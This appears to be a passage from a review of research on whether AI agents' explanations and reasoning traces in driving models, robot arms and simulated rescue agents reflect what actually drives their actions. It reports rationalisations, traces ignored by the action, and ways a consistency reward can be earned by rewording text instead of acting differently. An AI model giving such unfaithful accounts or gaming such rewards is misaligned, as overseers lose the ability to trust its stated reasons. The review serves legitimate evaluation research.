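Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. The move fits Search and Rescue equally well. If the decision path contains only questions about which rooms the agents have explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is searching. The researchers compared this with giving the model a sample of the agent's past situations and actions, or no information about its behaviour. An expert then judged whether GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy, using 20 explanations for each figure:

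| Agent's strategy | With decision path | With sampled behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moves | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moves | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as trying to rescue people, presumably because that is the obvious aim in a disaster. Its explanations were often right for Rescue agents, but only because rescuing people was their strategy.

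The path was less useful for identifying the agent's exact goal. When a searching agent was heading for a distant room, the explanation was right about its strategy 90 per cent of the time but about its destination only 25 per cent of the time.

### Invented reasons and correct predictions

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reports rates of hallucination, meaning invented facts or faulty reasoning. Depending on the situation, the rate was 0 to 15 per cent when the language model was given the decision path and 12 to 60 per cent when it was given no information about behaviour. These rates miss many rationalisations, because an explanation can describe the rooms correctly and still give a reason the agent didn't have. When searching agents made ambiguous moves, GPT-4 without behavioural information named the wrong strategy every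 time, yet its hallucination rate was only 22 per cent.

The researchers also had GPT-4 predict each agent's next action from its explanation. When the explanation was based on the decision path, GPT-4 was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time in most situations. For agents on a fixed route, it was right less often with these explanations (40 per cent) than with ones based on sampled behaviour (65 per cent), even though explanations based on sampled behaviour almost never identified the strategy. GPT-4 had detected in the sample that the agent kept moving north and south, which was enough to predict the next step without identifying the reason for it.

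Successfully predicting an agent's decisions from its explanations is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. This caution applies to *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026), which describes a language model trained to explain decisions and reports that its explanations helped people and other language models predict an agent's actual decisions.

Another way to keep a language model from relying on its assumptions is to let it run experiments. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) connect a language model to a driving simulator. In one case, a car cuts in front of another and slows down, and the second car changes lane. When the language model has the simulator remove the first car, the second stays in its lane. The model can then cite the first car as the cause, based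 on how the simulated driving policy reacts.

The method worked well for ordinary traffic but often failed when a driver behaved irrationally. The language models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so their simulation requests never covered the irrational behaviour. Gyevnár and colleagues used another language model to score the explanations against an expert's account on a five-point scale. The simulations raised the average score by 0.23 to 0.64 points, depending on the model. However, the researchers used the best-scoring explanation from several rounds of simulation, which gave their method an advantage over a baseline without such rounds.

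### When the tree misrepresents the policy

For a tree's path to be a good guide to the policy, the tree must at least choose the same actions. The researchers behind *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* measured this over 5,000 runs:

| Agent | Same action as the policy |
|---|---|
| Search medic / engineer | 88% / 83% |
| Rescue medic / engineer | 87% / 96% |
| Fixed medic / engineer | 100% / 100% |
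| Pacman | 78% |
| BabyAI (finding a ball on a grid) | 75% |

The system explains a move only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This avoids explaining a move the policy didn't make, but it leaves up to a quarter of the moves unexplained. Those may include the unusual moves that people most want to understand.

Even the perfect match for the fixed-route agents only shows that the tree predicts their movements. Like the tree fitted to the kitchen robot's log, this tree may rely on different factors from those the policy uses.

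The language model also has to choose which facts from the path to mention. One example in the researchers' prompt lists 32 facts, such as "medic is not in room (2, 4)", to explain a single move by the engineer. The human-written explanation for that example gives rubble in a nearby room as the likely reason and leaves out nearly everything else. It is much easier to read, but the tree doesn't show which of the 32 facts mattered most to the policy.

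The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how the policy actually decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, just as people predict what a pet will do without an accurate theory of its mind. That standard is reasonable for someone working alongside the robot, but not for a technician who has to correct the policy.

### The participant study

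Twenty-nine people from a university watched the search-and-rescue agents and predicted their next moves, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times higher with explanations based on the decision path than with any of three alternatives: no explanation, explanations based on sampled behaviour, or the path in template wording. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. Predictions were not significantly better with a human expert's explanations than with the path-based ones, but the study could have missed a difference because it had so few participants.

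The participants' preferences did not follow accuracy. They showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over those based on sampled behaviour, and they preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation based on sampled behaviour didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. The participants also could not reliably identify hallucinations. In the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, 40 people preferred the path-based explanations to those based on sampled behaviour, but hallucinations again made no significant difference to their choices.

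### Summaries of a whole policy

Some explanations describe an agent's general behaviour instead of a single move. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that writes such summaries. It records an agent's observations and actions as text, usually over 50 runs, and has GPT-4 Turbo describe the recurring patterns. GPT-4 Turbo writes several candidate summaries, and SySLLM selects one that is fairly typical of the set.

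To evaluate SySLLM's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who had trained such agents to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting a partial match as half. On average, the experts' summaries supported 84 per cent of SySLLM's claims (precision), and SySLLM covered 84 per cent of the experts' claims (recall). Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which a video cannot show even if the agent avoids walls.

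Some of the remaining 16 per cent of claims may be true but describe things nobody saw in two minutes of video, and some matched claims may be mistakes that the experts shared, so 16 per cent isn't the rate of invented reasons. One agent, in a survival game called Crafter, chose every action at random. SySLLM's summary of it describes a poor survival strategy and a lack of "learning from past failures", although the agent had no strategy and no means of learning. Yet this summary had the highest precision, 93 per cent. It may well describe what the agent did accurately, but agreement with observers can't show whether it describes the agent's decisions accurately.

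A further study with 192 people compared the summaries with videos of selected highlights. About three quarters preferred the text, and one participant praised it for explaining why an agent seemed to turn at random corners. But when participants matched a summary or a highlights video to the right agent, they were similarly accurate with either format. For one of the three agents, readers of the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

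Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, writes that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent. One remedy is to make claims specific enough to check against data. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that lists the conditions under which an agent takes an action, then checks how well the list represents the collected data and the task. A tester could check SySLLM's claim that one agent turns towards the nearest key or door by counting how often it does so in the recorded runs. A high count would confirm the pattern, but the agent might be turning towards whatever it saw first, which would often also be the nearest object.

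## Changing the text or the scene to see what the action depends on

If an agent turns towards the nearest door in nearly every recorded run, a tester can move the door and run the agent again to find out whether nearness is the reason. If the agent writes a reasoning trace before it acts, the tester can also edit the trace. Researchers have tried both changes on robot arms and driving models. Some of these models barely react to an edited trace, while others follow it closely.

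### Four edits

Suppose a car slows down after writing, "A pedestrian is at the kerb, so slow down." A tester can make four basic changes:

| Edit | Result that suggests dependence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace | The car no longer slows | The model may never have met an input without a trace, and may drive badly for that reason alone |
| Corrupt the trace, for example by changing "pedestrian" to "parked van" | The car slows less or not at all | Slowing may be right for a parked van too, so the edit is harmless |
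| Swap in a trace from another scene, such as "The road is clear, so speed up" | The car speeds up | The images contradict the new text, and the model may discount it |
| Remove the pedestrian from the scene | The car keeps its speed | The images may affect the text and the path separately, or a red light may be a reason to slow anyway |

An action that changes to match the new text is better evidence that the agent uses the text than a drop in performance is. A car that speeds up after reading "speed up" is using the words, but a car that swerves after the tester scrambles its trace may only be reacting to strange input.

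Different edits can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a language model that had to choose between two actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. After a special training stage, it chose correctly in 86.5 per cent of 400 cases when it could write a rationale first, and in 80.75 per cent when it could not. When it was given a plausible rationale for the wrong action, its accuracy was only 50.75 per cent. A test that only removed the rationale would have suggested that the rationale hardly mattered. Before the special training, the model's accuracy with the wrong rationale was 2.25 per cent, so training can make a model less likely to follow a wrong rationale. Such a model may still use the rationales it writes itself.

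Splicing text into a model can also disturb it, so a swap needs controls. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. When they used about 90 per cent of the borrowed reasoning, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9 per cent of 396 pairs, compared with 98.5 per cent of 396 control pairs in which the prompt and reasoning fitted together. The agents therefore usually followed the borrowed text, but the prompt still had some influence. The result was similar with only the first 10 per cent of the reasoning, so the agents were probably not just copying an action from its last line.

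### Driving models that plan well without traces

The strongest evidence that a trace can be irrelevant comes from driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built the DriveMind dataset from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs. DriveMind has about 50,000 samples covering 61 kinds of situation. The model receives camera images and text giving the car's current speed, its movements over the past three seconds and its next navigation target. It must then produce a trace, followed by a path for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the example traces after seeing the path the human driver took, so they are after-the-fact explanations, like the ones Gemini wrote for Foutter and colleagues.

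Song and colleagues trained a series of models on this data, leaving out different information each time. Most started from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. The test covered 14 types of situation, with 200 examples of each. An open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's path, and a closed-loop score rates how safely and smoothly the car drives in a simulator when it follows its own plans. Both run from 0 to 100. These are the scores for plans three seconds ahead:

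| Trace in training | Images | Text inputs | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| no | yes | all | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| no | no | all | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| yes | yes | no past movements | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| yes | yes | navigation only | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| yes | yes | none | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A model with neither images nor traces planned as well as the complete one. Removing the text inputs lowered the open-loop score by 38 points and raised the collision rate from 2.15 to 6.58 per cent. Results were similar for OmniDrive, an existing driving model, which lost about 36 open-loop points without the text inputs. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths did not make the traces more useful.

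Each row of the table is a separately trained model, so Song and colleagues removed the information in training as well as in use. The comparison shows that a model can learn to plan well without traces, but not whether the model that writes traces uses them. That model has different weights and may have learned to rely on traces even though it could have learned to plan without them. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) similarly warns that comparing models trained to reason before acting with models trained to act first and explain afterwards can't isolate the effect of the order in which a model produces its text and action, because the training differs.

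In a smaller experiment after training, Song and colleagues let the complete model write its trace, replaced the driving decision with an incompatible one from another situation, and let the model go on to produce the path. The scores were 92.4 and 92.2, almost the same as before. If the car had followed the replacement decisions, for instance by stopping where the human driver kept going, the scores should have dropped sharply. This swap is much better evidence than the training comparison for the researchers' view that the trace is a by-product of planning. However, the rest of the trace still described the original scene, and an average score can't show how many paths changed slightly.

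The scores also stayed at 92.4 and 92.3 when the images were replaced with a contradictory scene, again without retraining. Pedestrians appear only in the images, not in the text inputs. If the wrong images leave the plans just as good, pedestrians can't have been the reason for many of those plans, however often the traces mention them.

### Attention weights and false speed readings

In a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier piece of text or image as it produces the next. In the final layer, 27.0 per cent of the path's attention went to the car's speed, history and navigation, 19.4 per cent to the trace and 1.8 per cent to the images.

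The paper's conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected is stronger than these figures support. Nearly a fifth of the attention went to the trace, and in the early and middle layers the trace received more than the speed, history and navigation did. High attention wouldn't prove dependence either, since a network can attend to text without the text changing its output.

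Their other test, a probe that needs no retraining, adds a small false sideways speed to the text input and leaves the images unchanged. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the probe adds 10 per cent of that as sideways speed, the false reading would carry the car 3 metres to the side in three seconds. The researchers divide the actual shift in the planned endpoint by this distance. A ratio of 0 means that the false reading did not move the endpoint, and a ratio of 1 means that it moved the endpoint the full distance.

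In 300 situations, misstating the speed by 2 per cent moved the planned endpoint by 0.55 metres on average, as far as the error could explain (a ratio of 1.00). When the speed was wrong by 10 per cent, the endpoint moved by 5.89 metres, about twice as far as the error could explain (a ratio of 2.17). GPT-4o, a larger model not trained on this data, had a ratio of 1.35. Models rewarded for naming relevant traffic lights, signs and road users in their traces learned to do so, but one still moved its endpoint by 5.77 metres, so more accurate traces had not made its plans more stable.

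The probe measures how much a plan depends on the speed reading. A plan could depend heavily on speed and still use the trace, so a high ratio is only indirect evidence about the trace. A variant tests the trace more directly by mirroring the car's past movements, so that a drift to the left becomes a drift to the right. The models then reversed their planned manoeuvres to follow the mirrored history, although in every case the researchers inspected, the trace still gave reasons for the original direction.

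### Robots that can skip the reasoning

Deleting a trace is a fairer test if the model has learned to act without one. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained robot policies this way with a method called reasoning dropout. Training examples normally pair a trace with the action that follows it, and reasoning dropout omits the trace from some of them. The trained robot can then act with or without writing a trace, because it was trained on both.

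On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, the policy did equally well with its traces switched on or off, so it did not need them there. Without them it succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time, close to the 90.8 per cent of a policy that always reasoned first. Chen and colleagues suspect the tasks vary so little that the robot memorises what the traces would contain.

On more varied tasks with a real robot arm, the same kind of policy did better with its traces on. With them off, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The policy was trained both with and without traces, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the difference. The traces helped it act, but deleting them doesn't show which part of the text mattered.

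A trace might also help just by giving the network more steps of computation. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained policies to produce meaningless filler of similar length instead of reasoning. In simulation, these policies succeeded less often than a standard policy, by 3.8 percentage points on average, so the benefit of reasoning probably came from its content.

Some of that benefit doesn't depend on writing traces. One policy first learned to produce reasoning and then learned to produce only actions. In simulation, its success rate was 5.4 points higher than a standard policy's, even though it wrote no traces while acting. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better internal representations, because learning to describe where objects are teaches the network features that also help it move the arm. Better performance after training on traces therefore doesn't show that a robot uses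 them when it acts.

### Edits that change what the robot does

In other robots, the trace has a large effect. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a short trace before each batch of ten small movements. They changed object names in the instruction, the trace or both. "Turn on the stove", for example, might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each combination ran 600 times, across ten simulated tasks:

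| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the robot's own | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong object names | 76.5% |
| wrong object names | the robot's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| wrong object names | the trace it writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same instruction and starting positions. Replacing the trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The trace was the only input that still named the right goal, so a robot that chose its movements using only the images and the instruction could not have improved like this.

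Some details make the exact size of the effect uncertain. The replacement both removed a wrong trace and supplied a correct one, and Trinh and colleagues had no comparison with an empty trace. Their method of inserting text also duplicated the markers around it. When they reinserted the robot's own trace unchanged at one moment, its next movement changed slightly. Most of the replacement objects weren't in the scene, so the wrong instruction often named something the robot couldn't act on. This may have made the trace more influential than it would be against a wrong but feasible instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38.

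The correct trace worked largely as a second copy of the instruction. The experiment shows that the robot takes its target partly from the text, but doesn't test whether it uses the reasons written there.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested other parts of the trace by correcting mistakes. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with ten billion parameters, was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. It wrote that the light for traffic going straight was green and that it would accelerate. The researchers substituted a trace that identified the arrow and called for a stop. The model then planned to slow to a halt, and the best average distance between its planned path and the recorded path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

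Karnik and colleagues then built a separate model that estimates how likely the trace is to be correct as it is being written, and steers the choice of words when the estimate is low, without changing the driving model. Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, as judged by another AI model. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell by 30.4 per cent. The researchers had picked these drives because the unsteered model strayed far from the recorded path, so some of the improvement might have come from just running them again. But steering also did better than having the model write four traces and act on the best-rated one, which suggests that the corrections themselves helped.

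The same method had little effect on how many tasks DeepThinkVLA completed over 1,509 simulated runs, although correct claims about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent and correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. In one example, the robot wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese when it was still reaching for it, and correcting the sentence barely changed its movements.

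DeepThinkVLA responds strongly to some changes in its trace and weakly to others. Karnik and colleagues cite the earlier experiments as evidence that the arm's movements depend on the object names in the text but not on its spatial terms or the order of its steps. This robot's reports might therefore be faithful about which object it is reaching for but a rationalisation about why it is closing the gripper.

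### Why the results differ

One likely explanation for the DriveMind result is that the trace had little to add. A car's speed and recent movements usually determine most of its path over the next three seconds, as the success of the model without images suggests. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern across four sets of robot tasks. Wrong object names in the trace lowered performance by 19.3 points where only language specified the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points where the scene or the available objects narrowed it down. Tests on tasks that don't need the trace will therefore tend to find that the robot doesn't use it.

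This can't be the whole explanation, because the DriveMind model also kept to its path when its trace contained an incompatible decision. Alpamayo also had images and data on its own motion, yet it followed a corrected trace. Training may have made one model use its text and the other ignore it, but these experiments don't isolate the cause, since the models, data and edits all differ. GraspVLA, another robot model, followed its text even more closely in a test cited by Trinh and colleagues, which paired traces with instructions for different tasks. The robot carried out the task in the trace in 94.2 per cent of trials and never the task in the instruction.

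*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* likewise reports that a trace strongly influences the decision when the model has to write it before choosing the action. It also reports that traces can make stronger models perform worse. A trace can explain an action only if the action depends on it, but that dependence also lets mistakes in the trace affect the action, which may be why performance drops.

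### Better performance after training on traces

*ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for improving existing robot models with reasoning. Software labels about 75,000 recorded demonstrations with traces that describe the situation, the intended effect and the action that should produce it. The researchers then train the robot to choose actions using these traces. According to the *ARC* project page, this raised the π0.5 model's success rate on real robots from 9.5 to 91.7 per cent.

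An increase of this size doesn't prove that the robot acts for the reasons in its traces. When the researchers trained π0.5 only on correct traces, giving it a contradictory trace had little effect on its predicted actions. In ordinary training data, the trace and the right action always agree, so a network can learn the action from the camera images and ignore the text.

To prevent this, they replaced about 5 per cent of the traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, and penalised the model for producing that action anyway. If *d* is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements and *m* is a fixed margin, the penalty is based on:

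max(0, *m* − *d*)²

With *m* = 0.3, a difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 or more gives none. The model therefore has to act differently when the trace changes, but it doesn't necessarily have to do what the new trace describes. If the demonstration moves right and the contradictory trace calls for a move left, a robot that moves up far enough also avoids the penalty. The researchers had no recordings of the alternative actions, so they couldn't train the model to perform them. A tester would still have to give the finished robot a changed trace and see whether it does what the trace describes.

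Success rates also can't settle this because part of the higher success may come from a separate vision-language model's understanding of the scene. While the robot is working, that model writes the traces from the current camera images and the instruction. In one example, it updated them about once a second while the robot received 15 commands a second. As in Hi Robot, the text records the instructions that the arm received, but the reasons in it come from a model that doesn't control the arm.

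Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tried several models as the writer, and performance stayed similar. This is useful for anyone who wants to replace the writer, but competent models will often write similar traces for the same scene, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the trace is different. To study which parts of the trace mattered, they trained a separate robot on each version, which leaves the same uncertainty as the main DriveMind comparison.

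### Comparing stated factors with real ones

Editing the text can't test a report that comes after the decision, such as the kitchen robot's sentence about the blue cup. The measure by Matton and colleagues can, because it compares the factors an explanation states with the factors that influenced the decision, and doesn't require the explanation to influence anything.

Researchers developed this method for language models that answer written questions. A second language model rewrites a question with one concept changed, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, and keeps the rest realistic. If the answer tends to change, the concept was influential. A statistical model estimates the size of each effect for single questions and across the whole set. The researchers compare these effects with the concepts that the explanations present as influential. In one test, the explanations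 left out the influence of social bias on the answers. In another, on medical questions, they misrepresented which evidence had affected the answers.

For the kitchen robot, invented results from 100 requests might look like this:

| Factor | Changing it changes the choice | The robot gives it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 90 times | 20 times |
| Favourite colour | 2 times | 75 times |
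| Size of the cup | 40 times | 45 times |

The robot usually leaves out the effect of distance and claims an effect of colour that hardly exists. It names size about as often as size affects its decisions, but the totals don't show whether it does so in the same cases, which is a good reason to estimate effects for single decisions as well as for the whole set.

Applying the measure to an embodied agent would mean changing the scene, which is harder than rewriting a sentence. To change a cup's distance, the tester has to move the cup, edit the camera images or use a simulator. An edited image has to agree with every other camera and sensor and with later images, or the robot may react to the contradiction instead of the new distance. Moving a cup can also change its lighting or hide it behind another cup, so the tester has to check that distance was the only relevant change.

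The tester also needs to define a changed decision. A multiple-choice answer either changes or doesn't, but a car's path changes slightly on every run. The tester can sort paths into manoeuvres, such as stopping or turning left, or measure how much the path varies without an edit and count only larger differences. The tester should compare the first decision after the edit, because after a few seconds the car is in a different place than in the unedited run and faces different choices.

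Testing six factors in 50 scenes, with ten repetitions of each combination, requires 3,000 changed runs, plus 500 unchanged ones for comparison. At two minutes per run, this would take about 117 hours on a real robot. A simulator is much faster, but a policy may depend on different factors in simulation than in a real kitchen.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a real reason. If a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, it will stay stopped when the tester removes the pedestrian, and also when the tester turns the light green but leaves the pedestrian there. Each test would suggest that the factor it changed had no influence, and "I stopped for the red light" would look like a rationalisation. The tester has to change both factors together to see that the car was responding to at least one of them.

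## Scoring and enforcing agreement between text and action

To find out what a car's path depends on, a tester has to alter scenes or traces and run the model many times. Checking whether the trace and the path agree takes only one run and a judge, which can be a short program or another AI model. This takes little enough computation to repeat millions of times, so developers also use agreement scores outside testing. Some reward a model in training when its path fits its words. Others have the robot discard proposed movements that don't fit its plan. Both practices can raise text-action consistency, but they also make it weaker evidence of faithfulness, because words and actions can be made to agree in more than one way.

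### NVIDIA's consistency reward

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving models, with 10 to 34 billion parameters according to the company's *LLM Info*. It includes Alpamayo 1.5, which slowed for the yellow arrow when Karnik and colleagues corrected its trace. An Alpamayo model first writes a trace that links a driving decision to its causes, and a second network, the action expert, then works out the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how every layer of the action expert can draw on the trace and on what the language model has stored about the images and the car's past motion. The action expert can therefore work out a path without relying on the trace.

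NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the design, warns that a model trained only to imitate examples may write one thing and do another. To address this, NVIDIA adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same scene, software scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Part of the score is a consistency reward. A program converts the planned path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", and works out from the trace what the car is supposed to do. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Slow down for the cyclist and stay in lane" gets 1 if the path slows and stays straight, but 0 if the car keeps its speed. A trace that the program can't interpret also gets 0, so the model gains nothing by being vague about the manoeuvre.

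The rule doesn't check whether the stated reason is true, so "Slow down for the speed bump" would earn the same point on the same path even if the road had no speed bump. If the trace calls for slowing and the path doesn't slow, the model can earn the point by learning either to brake or to write "keep going". Other rewards favour paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. When the path already meets those standards, changing the words is the easier way to earn the point.

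For a separate reward, a large reasoning model scores the stated reason from 0 to 5 by comparing the trace with a reference trace for the same scene. People or GPT-5 wrote the references. They could see video of what the car did next, but had to pick causes from the two seconds before the decision. Their instructions also favour the immediate cause, so if a car stops behind another car at a red light, the reference should cite the car ahead and not the light. A model rewarded for matching these references will learn to cite the car ahead, even if its own path depends on the light.

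*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and the reasoning's consistency with the action by 37 per cent. A large reasoning model scored the reasoning quality, and the same kind of model supplied the reward. Both figures are evidence that the training improved what it rewarded. The reinforcement learning works on paths written as a series of tokens, but at run time the action expert produces the path, so any agreement the model learns with one kind of path has to carry over to the other.

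### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affected an Alpamayo model's reasoning. They ran the model from before and after this training on the same 200 driving scenes. An annotator saw the camera image and both reasoning traces, then judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version planned a path closer to the real one, both from side to side and along the road.

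If the newer version drove better because it reasoned better, its advantage should have been largest where its trace had improved. The side-to-side position of its paths improved most reliably in those scenes, but it also improved where both traces misdescribed the road and where the annotator preferred the older trace. When the two traces were of similar quality, the gains in position along the road were about the same whether or not the traces fitted the scene.

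Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive, which is fair. The 200 scenes fall into six groups averaging about 33 scenes each, and a win rate from a group that size is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The comparison also can't show that the paths didn't depend on the traces, because the annotator only read the traces and nobody changed them. It does suggest that much of the improvement came from something other than better text.

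### A critic for five links

Foutter and colleagues instead propose rewarding agreement at every step of the trace, not just at the end. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. For each of the five links in their trace consistency score, it outputs the probability that the two linked parts agree.

To learn this, Pinocchio needed examples of disagreement as well as agreement. The researchers assembled 40,000 records, in equal parts from four sources:

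- traces that Gemini had written for real drives, most of them presumably sound
- the planner's own output before reinforcement learning, with its natural mistakes
- records in which software had replaced one part, such as the justification, with the same part from another scene
- records in which Gemini had planted one subtle contradiction, for instance by turning a crossing vehicle into a parked one

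Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link in every record as consistent or inconsistent. Four people labelled the same links in 100 traces to check Gemini's labels. The table compares Gemini's labels with the majority label of the four, leaving out ties. It also gives Pinocchio's accuracy, measured against Gemini's labels, on 250 records that it had not seen in training. This figure is the average of its accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent links, so a critic that always answered "consistent" would score 50 per cent.

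| Link | Gemini agrees with the majority | Pinocchio agrees with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | 78 of 90 | 81% |
| Scene description and justification | 79 of 91 | 78% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 90 of 95 | 94% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 83 of 94 | 88% |
| Justification and path | 83 of 94 | 90% |

These figures are respectable for a hard task. People also disagreed with each other, most of all about whether a description fitted the image. On that question, the average agreement between two people was 0.475, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one annotator hardly agreed with the other three. Leaving out ties removes the hardest cases, which probably raises Gemini's scores. Pinocchio inherits Gemini's mistakes and adds its own, so its agreement with people is probably lower than the right-hand column suggests.

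The paper's definition of the second link also differs from the instructions for Gemini printed in the appendix. The definition is a comparison of the justification with the scene description, but the instructions are to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. A trace whose description and justification contradict each other could therefore pass this check, although the check on the description might still catch the error.

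### Training against the critic

Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio to train a planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The planner wrote 16 answers for each scene. Each answer's reward was the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, plus a small bonus for the correct format, minus the answer's path error (the average distance in metres from the human driver's path).

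Because the sum uses logarithms, one broken link lowers it sharply. If Pinocchio assigns all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is 5 × ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If it assigns one of them 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.0. This drop penalizes the planner as much as planning a path that is 4.5 metres further off on average.

The researchers compared this with four other rewards, starting each time from the same planner. They then tested all the versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging whether each trace passed all five checks:

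| Reward | Path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| A general model's score for matching the reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| The trace makes the planner more confident in its path | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| The planner is more confident in its path with its own trace than with a swapped one | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
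| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training with Pinocchio gave the highest consistency but produced about 4 per cent more path error than training on path error alone. The general model in the third row used the same 0-to-5 scale as NVIDIA's critic and had no special training, yet it came within 4 percentage points of Pinocchio. On American roads, the difference was 2.4 points. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two links that involve the path, while the general model did better on the two that concern what is in the scene, where Pinocchio is least accurate.

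The second row may be the most informative, because consistency rose by almost 16 points even though the reward ignored the text. This is probably because the planner had learned from traces written to fit the paths of human drivers. As its own paths came closer to the human ones, they also came closer to what the text described. Text and path can therefore agree more often without either having more influence on the other, and some of the gain with Pinocchio may have the same cause.

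Only the two rewards in the table based on the planner's confidence require the path to depend on the text. A planner that ignored its trace would be equally confident in its path with any trace, so it would get no reward from them. The reward based on swapped traces raised consistency by about 16 points, but so did training on path error alone, and the other confidence reward lowered it slightly. Neither reward measures consistency directly. A better test would have been to overwrite the traces of all six planners and count how often the path changed to match. Foutter and colleagues don't report such a test, so a planner in the fifth row might rely on its text more than the one trained with Pinocchio does.

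### Sixty-six inserted hazards

In one experiment, Foutter and colleagues did intervene, but on the scene rather than the text. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint a hazard into each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a car driving on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist. Each model planned a path for the original image and for the altered one. Gemini compared the two responses and gave 0 to 2 points each for the text, the path, and how well they fitted each other and the hazard. Only a score of 2 counted as a success.

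The paper reports that the planner trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5, based on the combined score of 7.6 against 4.6 per cent. Each model gave one scored answer per scene, so the percentages correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, and they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
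| Trained with the general model | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Trained on path error only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66, perhaps because the judge could not score one of them.

The 1.6-fold gain is thus five successes against three. If each of the eight successes had been equally likely to go to either model, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur about 73 per cent of the time. The result is almost no evidence that training for consistency makes a planner respond better to rare events. The difference in paths, 21 against 10, is harder to attribute to chance, but Alpamayo is a different model with different training. The planner trained on path error alone is a fairer comparison, and the difference there, 21 against 16, could easily be chance.

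Foutter and colleagues describe the scores as a directional signal, not a measure of driving ability, and note that every model did badly. In an example they give, a cyclist appeared in the road. The planner trained on path error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The planner trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake, and it braked.

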